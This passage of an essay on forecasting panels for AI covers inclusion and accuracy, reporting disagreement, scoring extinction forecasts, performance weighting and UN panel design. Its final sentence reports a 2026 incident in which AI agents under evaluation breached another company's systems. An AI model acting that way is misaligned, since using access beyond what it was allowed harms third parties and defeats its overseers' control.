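| Public | 50% | 26 points | −37 | −7 |
| Equal mix | 62.5% | 27 points | −24.5 | +5.5 |

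Adding the public to the experts raises the spread of forecasts from about 22 points to 27, whichever version of the test is used. It doubles the error on the corrected test. On the faulty test, the two groups' forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the final score, and the mixture's forecast would be more accurate than either. The mixture's forecast is more accurate than the experts' if the final score is below about 69%, the midpoint between the two.

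The public probably deserves little credit for that second result, since few people can have said 50% because they suspected errors in the answer key. The ceiling is also probably higher than 57%, because some of the errors must have been too minor to stop a model's answer from counting as correct. The corrected test is a better measure of how good AI will be at mathematics, and on that measure including the public would have widened the spread in the wrong direction. The typical member of the public gave only a 25% chance of a score above 65%.

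The combined forecast also depends on how much weight each member gets. If LEAP's roughly 1,400 members of the public and 339 experts had all counted equally, the combined forecast would have been about 55%, only five points above the public's own and 32 points below 87%.

### How readers take disagreement

If new members with different views widen the spread of forecasts, outsiders may trust the panel more because their side is represented. But they will also see more disagreement, and several experiments suggest that people dislike disagreement among experts more than they dislike vagueness.

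The psychologist Michael Smithson called this conflict aversion in a 1999 paper of that name. He compared two ways of conveying roughly the same information. In one, two equally believable sources agree on a vague answer. In the other, they give precise answers that conflict. People tended to prefer the vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible.

Professionals can react in the same way when money is involved. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and still more when the uncertainty came from disagreement between experts rather than from an imprecise estimate. Cabantous and colleagues (2011) later found the same pattern among US insurers for floods and hurricanes. For house fires, however, the insurers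 charged less when experts disagreed than when the estimate was imprecise. Insurers know a great deal about house fires, so perhaps they felt able to decide which expert was right.

Gustafson and Rice (2020) drew a similar distinction in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, which sorted experiments by the kind of uncertainty the audience saw. Disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, such as making the science seem less credible. Numerical ranges and probabilities generally had positive effects or none. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Admitting uncertainty about a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

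A panel's spread can look like a numerical range or like disagreement among experts. A newspaper could report LEAP's forecast for working hours as "between 7% and 35%", a numerical range that is probably harmless. Another could report that a quarter of the experts say 9% or less and a quarter say 30% or more, which readers would see as disagreement. Neither description is wrong, since about half the variance in the pool comes from disagreement, so choosing between them is part of deciding how to report a spread.

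So inclusion may undo some of the trust it was meant to build, though how much is unknown. Citizens might well trust a more diverse panel more but trust its forecast less. The experiments on mixed panels, such as Chow and Han's on refugee policy, gave participants a single agreed conclusion, so they measured the benefit of visible diversity without the disagreement that often comes with it. Most experiments on conflict presented two sources that disagreed and left out panel membership. No study seems to have tested a more diverse panel that also reports a wider spread, as a real one often would.

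Officials, unlike the public, may hardly react at all. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of evaluations of development programmes. The participants paid too little attention to how precise the results were, which the economists call variance neglect. They also responded more to good news than to bad.

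If officials read forecasts in this way, a wider spread won't reduce their trust in the panel much, but they won't benefit from it either. For example, a ministry might need to plan for the 75th percentile because underestimates harm it more than overestimates. For working hours, the 75th percentile in LEAP's pooled distribution is 34.6%. A ministry that looks only at the median will plan for about half of that, just as it would have if every expert had agreed on 18%. Variance neglect might be weaker for a panel whose members visibly disagree, though, because an open argument between experts is harder to overlook than a confidence interval around one study's result.

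### When agreement makes the range too narrow

An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and report less uncertainty than its members have. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across all its emissions scenarios. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up, but the existing models couldn't reproduce this, and the scientists did not agree on how to quantify it.

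*The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the search for agreement had led the panel to play down the possibility of a much larger rise. The panel's report said in its text that it could not rule out higher values, but the numbers reached more people than this caveat did. The previous report, from 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. Anyone who compared the two ranges could easily have concluded that the worst case had become less bad, just as the evidence on ice was getting more worrying. Part of the difference came from changes in how the panel calculated its ranges.

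Later reports projected a larger rise. For the highest emissions, the 2007 range was 26 to 59 centimetres, while the 2021 report gave 63 to 101 centimetres for a broadly similar scenario with slightly different start and end dates. What the scientists had left out in 2007 could only add to the rise, so omitting it made the range too low as well as too narrow. The nine forecasters would be doing something similar if they asked the tenth member to leave because they couldn't agree on how seriously to take 2052, and then published their own range as the panel's.

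Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. The IPCC's side has some merit, since an organisation that promises to assess published science is in a difficult position when that science contains no defensible number. A forecasting panel doesn't have that excuse, because its members give personal probabilities and can do so without a model.

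Scientists who were worried about ice sheets took part in the IPCC, but the procedure for agreeing on a common text kept their worry out of the headline range. Pouget and colleagues describe a small remedy used in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024), whose advisers from thirty countries could record dissenting views. The Irish representative used this option to object that the report's tone was "excessively negative". Readers could see that someone disagreed, and in which direction, without the chair having to soften the text.

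### Honest information or a free choice

Supporters of diverse panels can argue that a wide spread accurately reflects expert opinion. If respected people disagree about AI, leaving some of them off the panel does not resolve their disagreement. Officials will eventually hear from the missing experts, perhaps after committing money based on a forecast that looked more certain than it was.

That is right about opinion, but the spread isn't necessarily good information about the outcome. When the member who said 2052 joined the panel, the standard deviation tripled, though nothing about AI had changed. It is therefore risky to compare one panel's spread with another's, or to treat a wider range after recruitment as evidence that the future has become harder to predict. Comparing the same panel's spread across questions makes more sense, although the evidence from Reia and Fontanari's economists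 and Nobre and Fontanari's guessers is mixed on whether a wide spread goes with a worse average.

The opposing argument is that a forecast is supposed to constrain officials, and one that runs from 7% to 35% of working hours may not. A labour minister who wants a retraining budget can quote the top of the range, a finance minister who doesn't want to pay for it can quote the bottom, and both can say they are following the experts.

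But officials can do this without a diverse panel, by choosing between experts. In August 2025 Elon Musk called a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 "about right". The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, and a quarter expected it to fall by more than 4%. A minister who can choose between Musk and a sceptical economist has far more freedom than one who has to stay within LEAP's range. A narrow panel doesn't take that freedom away, because anyone who dislikes its forecast can commission another.

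The objection is much stronger against a bare range than against a distribution. People given only a range are tempted to choose a number from it, but they don't need to choose when every value has a probability. Suppose a retraining programme costs $10 million and will save $50 million if AI assists more than about 35% of working hours in 2030. The chance of that in LEAP's pooled forecast is about a quarter, so the expected saving is about $12.5 million and the programme is worth funding. The finance minister who quotes 7% is citing the 25th percentile of the same forecast, not a rival one, and anyone with the distribution can point out that it gives a three-in-four chance of a higher figure.

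This defence works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If LEAP's pool is too wide and the true chance is 15%, the expected saving is $7.5 million and the programme loses money. Supporters of wide spreads therefore have the better case, provided somebody checks the calibration. LEAP's calibration is simple to check in principle, because over many questions about different subjects, about half the outcomes should fall inside the middle half of the pooled distribution. If far more than half do, the pool is too wide and the organisers can justify narrowing it, while a share far below half would mean the panel was overconfident despite its disagreement. Many of LEAP's deadlines fall around the end of 2027, so the first serious test is about a year away. Nobody will be able to run such a test on forecasts of human extinction, on which the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament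 differed about eightfold.

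## Questions that cannot be scored in time

A rule that includes diverse panels only if they score better can work for forecasts of next year's benchmark results. It fails for the questions policymakers worry about most, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, because the outcomes are decades away and the worst of them would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Forecasts on less extreme subjects can also take decades to score. For *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used forecasts from research that began in 1988 and analyzed them in 2022 and 2023.

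### Extinction forecasts and short-run accuracy

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, but estimates varied widely within each group. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from close to zero to 1%. So a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at least twelve times as high as three-quarters of the superforecasters did.

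An official choosing between these groups would ask whose forecasts have been better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

A real relationship could still exist. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and the institute had 38. Luck in the accuracy scores pushes any measured correlation towards zero, and with at most 169 participants a correlation of 0.15 could easily go unnoticed. But an organiser who wants to exclude either group today can't cite the record as a reason.

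Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest why people might forecast differently over the short run and the long run. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers think that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. If so, a good short-run record partly reflects the forecaster's knowledge that an answer is coming, and is a poor guide to how the same person forecasts when no answer is expected.

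Short-run questions can also miss what people disagree about. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect human-level machines later than others do without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards them. Two people who differ in this way could make the same FrontierMath forecasts every year and get the same scores, yet disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive, which is the question a government cares about.

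Smaller disasters might make better proxies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, so this question may resolve fairly soon. But the superforecasters, who were much less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, were slightly more worried about these smaller disasters. Forecasters who are right about disasters of this size may therefore not be right about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10%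 if it is rapid.

### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring would not reveal inflated forecasts of extinction even if we could collect an enormous number of them. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

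The Brier figure comes from comparing a tiny difference in skill with a lot of luck:

1. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On the rest, G is exactly as good as F.
2. On a rare event with a true probability of *p*, G's expected extra penalty is (0.01 − *p*)². This averages about 0.000033 over the rare events, and so about 0.00000033 over all events.
3. Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score varies from one event to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. F and G answer different questions, so their luck doesn't cancel. After *N* events each, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.28/√*N*.
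4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected gap is about 1.64 of these standard deviations, which takes roughly 1.9 trillion events.

Under the logarithmic score, G's average loss is about 75 times larger, at 0.000025, but luck also adds more variation, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per event. The same calculation gives about two billion events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million is, if anything, too low.

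The numbers are this extreme partly because F and G answer different questions, whereas members of a forecasting panel answer the same ones. On a shared list, F and G would get identical scores for every event at or above 1%, so luck on those events would not affect the comparison. By my calculation, between 100,000 and 150,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, of which 1,000 to 1,500 would concern events rarer than 1%. That is far short of a trillion but still more than five hundred times the number of questions in the 2022 tournament.

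Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events that really happen one time in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call the overestimation of rare risks undetectable. Their other objection, that extinction has no comparable events, is more serious. The check requires 300 separate events that the forecaster judges the same way as extinction, and someone could be excellent on bank failures and volcanic eruptions and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand.

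Statisticians have found related problems with forecasts of extreme quantities. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that a forecast can score almost as well as the true distribution and still be badly wrong about the extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecast can be well calibrated in the ordinary sense but not for extremes. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns that trying to fix such problems by scoring people only on the catastrophes that happened rewards anyone who always predicts one. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who answered 100% every time would get a perfect score.

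### Hickman's case for unscored numbers

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful even for events with no precedent. Words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and people understand them very differently. Hickman doesn't challenge the arithmetic about F and G.

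Two people can also use numbers to find out why they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

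The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. This error supports Hickman's case, because we can find it without waiting for any outcome. We would not have found it if the first person had said only "almost certainly not".

Hickman also thinks policymakers benefit mostly from learning what the precursors to a catastrophe would look like, and less from knowing the exact distribution of extinction forecasts. On that view, a varied panel could be worth having for the warning signs its members think of, even if nobody ever learns whether its aggregate forecast was accurate.

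### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

If no outcome will be available in time, an organiser can score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best predict its median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

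This can go wrong if people expect each other to be lazy. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers suggest including someone who everybody knows will do the work. If Anna is that person, Bob and Charlie have to do the work too in order to match her answer.

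The method did well in an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and Covid cases, less than four weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win prizes, a second that the prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that they would draw the winners at random. Relative to the third group's average, the three groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 standard deviations respectively, where lower is better. Predicting the superforecasters therefore worked about as well as predicting the outcomes, though it did slightly worse on a second measure, which used all five of the percentiles people gave.

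Anyone who made an effort could find useful evidence on those questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort would turn up such evidence on extinction, and if effort doesn't bring forecasters closer to the truth, they have no reason to converge on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public, so participants in a future round could start from those and adjust them a little.

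Reciprocal scoring poses a further problem for diverse panels because it can discourage newcomers from using knowledge that only they have, even if they were recruited for it. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has found an important article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. But if hardly anyone else reads the language and each person's chance is 1%, they will all miss it 60% of the time. Even if one of them finds it, that person has to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median, so the forecaster may score better by leaving the information out.

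The 2022 tournament used a milder version for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. In an account of the AI results written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compares the median extinction forecasts of all participants with those of the 20% of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts.

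| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were mostly less worried about extinction. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting AI, this is a reason to prefer the lower figures. A simpler explanation is that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, probably because they assumed that others thought as they did. Someone with a typical opinion who makes the same assumption will score well without any special insight. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are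 a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts together. The top fifth of the experts was only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

The choice of panel members also determines what counts as a good answer. A forecaster does best to predict 0.38% if scored against the superforecasters' median, but 3% if scored against the experts' median, even though the facts about AI are the same in both cases.

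### When the panel's own vote settles the question

One LEAP question asked experts to forecast the panel's own later judgment. In the first wave, the organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

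Critics on an online forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is the expected share, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%. Another panelist might give the same answer because they expect 34% of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

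The institute accepted the point and revised its paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the design, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote at least gives the forecasters something to be scored on. Ezra Karger added that even a panelist who would choose "rapid" no matter what can usefully predict what the others will choose. That is a fair defence of including the question, but the critics were right that the organisers should also have asked for the plain probability, which is what readers want to know. The dispute was about one question out of 18, and LEAP's questions on topics such as electricity use don't depend on a vote.

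A vote matters even more when the question has a threshold. The experts' median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals comes from such a question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Suppose that in some future year 80% of the panel's AI optimists and 30% of its sceptics agree. With the same AI systems, the threshold is met if half the panel are optimists, because 55% of panelists agree, but not if 35% are optimists, because only 47.5% agree.

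Recruitment and dropout could therefore change the outcome as well as the forecasts. If the organisers added sceptics and the panel then scored better, members might only have become better at guessing how their colleagues would vote. The panel also might not last until the vote at the end of 2030, because LEAP's planned minimum of three years ends in 2028.

### Whether legitimacy has to decide

Legitimacy alone may not be enough to decide who sits on a panel, even when accuracy can't be scored. The argument for relying on it is that if scores can't show which group is more accurate, the only reason left for preferring one panel to another is that people accept it or ought to.

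But we can have evidence about a forecast without a score, such as the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down. According to Hadshar, some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little incentive to make the large effort needed to kill them. Others argued that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. Someone who gives a 3% chance of fewer than 5,000 survivors ought to have an answer to the point about remote places, and readers can check whether they do.

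New evidence can also cast doubt on parts of a long-run forecast. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they gave a median of 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. In 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2047. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2047, and 40% of 1% is 0.4%, already nearly double the earlier forecast. This check is rough because the definitions of AGI differ, medians don't combine neatly, and superforecasters may no longer accept the 1%. But someone who still holds the old 0.225% and now expects AGI by mid-century would need to explain how the two fit together.

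Choosing panel members to win acceptance can also make a poorly founded estimate look reliable. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was one in 15 million when they answered as a 1-in-*X* chance and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Balancing a panel by region or political party would not correct this sensitivity to the answer format, but it might well make officials more willing to act on the estimate.

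The argument works better as a rule about exclusion. If no group can show greater skill, an organiser who leaves one out needs some other reason. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if any of the extinction forecasts deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. That is the right sort of reason, but it can hardly justify a panel with no AI experts, because the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks don't justify excluding superforecasters either, since short-run accuracy wasn't associated with any particular view of long-run risk. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and may provide a better reason. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance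 and experts 9%.

Under this rule, an organiser can still fairly leave out people who contradict themselves or have never looked at the arguments, whether or not anyone will ever score the question. The rule also doesn't set how much weight each group should get. The ordinary mean of the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 is 1.69%, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.07%. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 1.5% would act on the first figure but not the second.

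## Panel designs that serve both aims

The organiser of a forecasting panel can decide who sits on it separately from how much each member's forecast counts. They can recruit from every region and camp and then take a median, which a lone dissenter barely affects, or give some members ten times the weight of others. In principle, then, they can choose members for legitimacy and a combining rule for accuracy. Several existing designs use this separation, and an organiser can mix them.

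### Weights that members earn

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by performance, which he calls the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Besides the questions the organiser cares about, panel members answer about ten "seed" questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the members don't.

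For each seed question, a member gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organiser counts the shares *s* that actually fell into each interval and compares them with the expected shares *p*, using the statistic

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions. A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom turns this into a probability: how often a member whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by luck. Cooke calls that probability the member's statistical accuracy. A second score, information, is higher for members who give narrower ranges. A member's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

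Here is an invented example with three experts, ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 52% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 48% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but they contained only half of the true answers when they should have contained 90%. Even without the cutoff, C would have received only 3% of the weight. If the three experts' central forecasts for an AI milestone are 2034, 2036 and 2052, the mean is about 2041 with equal weights and 2035 with the weights they earned.

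If the organiser recruited C for an unusual outlook, the method has removed that outlook from the forecast. But it can also give an unknown researcher more weight than a famous one. In Resources magazine, Cooke writes that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, which are roughly what LEAP used to find its experts.

### How earned weights compare with equal ones

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. To test whether the experts in each study differed only by luck, the researchers randomly reassigned their answers to imaginary experts 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck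 alone would have produced that result in two or three.

They then set weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest and repeated this for every possible split. Earned weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy was a little lower with earned weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

This is good evidence, but the comparison used Cooke's own measure, the same product of scores that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises a similar objection to an earlier set of 45 studies, in which earned weights won 44 of the comparisons on the same questions that had determined the weights. Independent tests were less favourable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports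 that one researcher found earned weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that two others found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed question at a time, as those tests did, is biased against earned weights. They also cite an analysis of plain distance from the truth, in which the weighted median was closer in 74% of the held-out predictions.

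Much of the benefit doesn't require performance weights. Cooke and colleagues compared the median of a pooled distribution with the more common practice of averaging the members' medians. The average of medians had errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted pool's and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted pool's. They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of 39%. Pooling with equal weights reduces error by 32%, and performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12%.

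In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The true figure was 200, and the median of the pooled distribution was close to that. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke reports that making panels more diverse worsened the average of their point forecasts but improved statistical accuracy when members gave whole distributions. An organiser who wants a varied panel should therefore ask every member for percentiles, as LEAP does. LEAP's usual headline figure is a median of medians, which already avoids most of the problem with averaging.

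Weighting the panel's forecasts probably matters more as recruitment widens. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which treats language models as the experts, found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile once unreliable ones were added.

Ten seed questions are also very few for judging a member's calibration. A well-calibrated member, whose 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes, will still miss two or more out of ten about 26% of the time. An overconfident member, whose 90% ranges contain only 80% of outcomes, will miss no more than one about 38% of the time and so appear well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that it takes 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

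The weights can therefore be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Twelve experts never received any weight. Seven of the other eight received anything from all of the weight to none, depending on which three questions were left out. An organiser would find it hard to tell a government that its nominee had no influence because of the choice of a few seed questions.

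### Reporting each group on its own

LEAP and the 2022 tournament publish separate forecasts for experts and superforecasters, and LEAP also publishes the public's. The organisers therefore don't have to guess in advance which group deserves more weight, and they can score each group later. Everyone can see what their own group predicted.

Reporting each group's forecast separately is especially useful when the average would be far from every group's view. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% and another put it at 20%. The average is about 10%, which is about eighty times the first group's estimate and half the second's.

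But an official making a decision still needs to combine the groups' forecasts or choose between them, and may choose the more convenient one. An organiser can limit this by also publishing a combined forecast using a rule fixed in advance, although that reopens the argument about how to weight the groups.

Someone also has to decide how to group the experts. LEAP reports results by profession, but most of the disagreement among its experts is within professions. Dividing the same experts into those who expect rapid progress and those who don't would make the panel look far more polarised.

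Small groups are another problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. That is enough people to report results by sector, but an average of seven per country is too few to report them by nationality. On LEAP's question about working hours, experts' central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If those forecasts follow a bell curve, the medians of two groups of ten drawn at random from these experts would differ by something like eight points through chance alone, and a newspaper could easily report that gap as a disagreement between two countries.

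### Weighting views instead of people

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how strongly the ground might shake over periods much longer than any earthquake record. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates for the same sites in the eastern United States. Part of the gap came from one expert on one study's panel, whose unusual model of ground motion greatly raised the average. US regulators and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure, and US practice still follows revised versions of its 1997 guidelines.

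Under the guidelines, a study should represent the centre, body and range of expert views, meaning the best estimate, the bulk of opinion around it and the extremes that a competent person could defend. The 1997 version referred to the views of the informed technical community, while 2012 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission referred to technically defensible interpretations. The change matters for diverse panels because the number of experts who hold a view, whether many or only one, doesn't determine whether it is defensible.

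A thorough SSHAC study separates two roles that most forecasting panels combine:

1. The organisers assemble the data and work out which disagreements affect the result most.
2. Proponents present rival models at a workshop and defend them against one another.
3. Evaluators, who have to judge every model impartially even if they built one of them, place the defensible models on the branches of a "logic tree" and give each branch a weight.
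4. A separate group of reviewers follows the whole process and can object that the evaluators have left out a view or weighted it badly.

An AI panel could do the same. Suppose its evaluators find three defensible arguments about when a milestone will be reached: current trends continue (2031), progress slows as data runs short (2038), or some necessary ability needs a new discovery (2052). With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the mean is about 2037. If seven of the panel's ten members hold the first view for the same reasons, its weight stays at 50% rather than rising to 70%. This deals with shared error more directly than a vote does, because an argument doesn't get stronger when several people repeat it.

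The design also keeps a dissenting view in the forecast after the dissenter has left. Its weakness is that the weights depend on the evaluators' judgment. Nobody will soon be able to check a forecast of a one-in-10,000-year earthquake, or many forecasts about AI, so someone who distrusts the evaluators has little reason to trust the result. The work can also take years, and the AI systems in question may be obsolete by then.

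### Two bodies with different jobs

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between institutions. The UN would run a broad assessment on a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse that body's choice of questions, but the scientists would have editorial control. Pouget and colleagues thought this would let the scientists attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise if they helped draft them.

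They wanted the two processes to share advisers and staff and to sign a formal agreement, but not to depend on each other. If the scientists had to wait for the UN, they could no longer work quickly. If the UN relied on the scientists alone, some countries might feel excluded and reject its report.

The UN instead created a panel that reports every year, and governments don't approve its text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had co-hosted the workshop behind the 2024 proposal. By May 2025, when a UN draft already called for annual reports, the initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) was recommending that working groups report every six months. The panel can also publish short briefs between reports, though Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The first came out in September 2026 as an unedited advance version. According to the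 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief assessed an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

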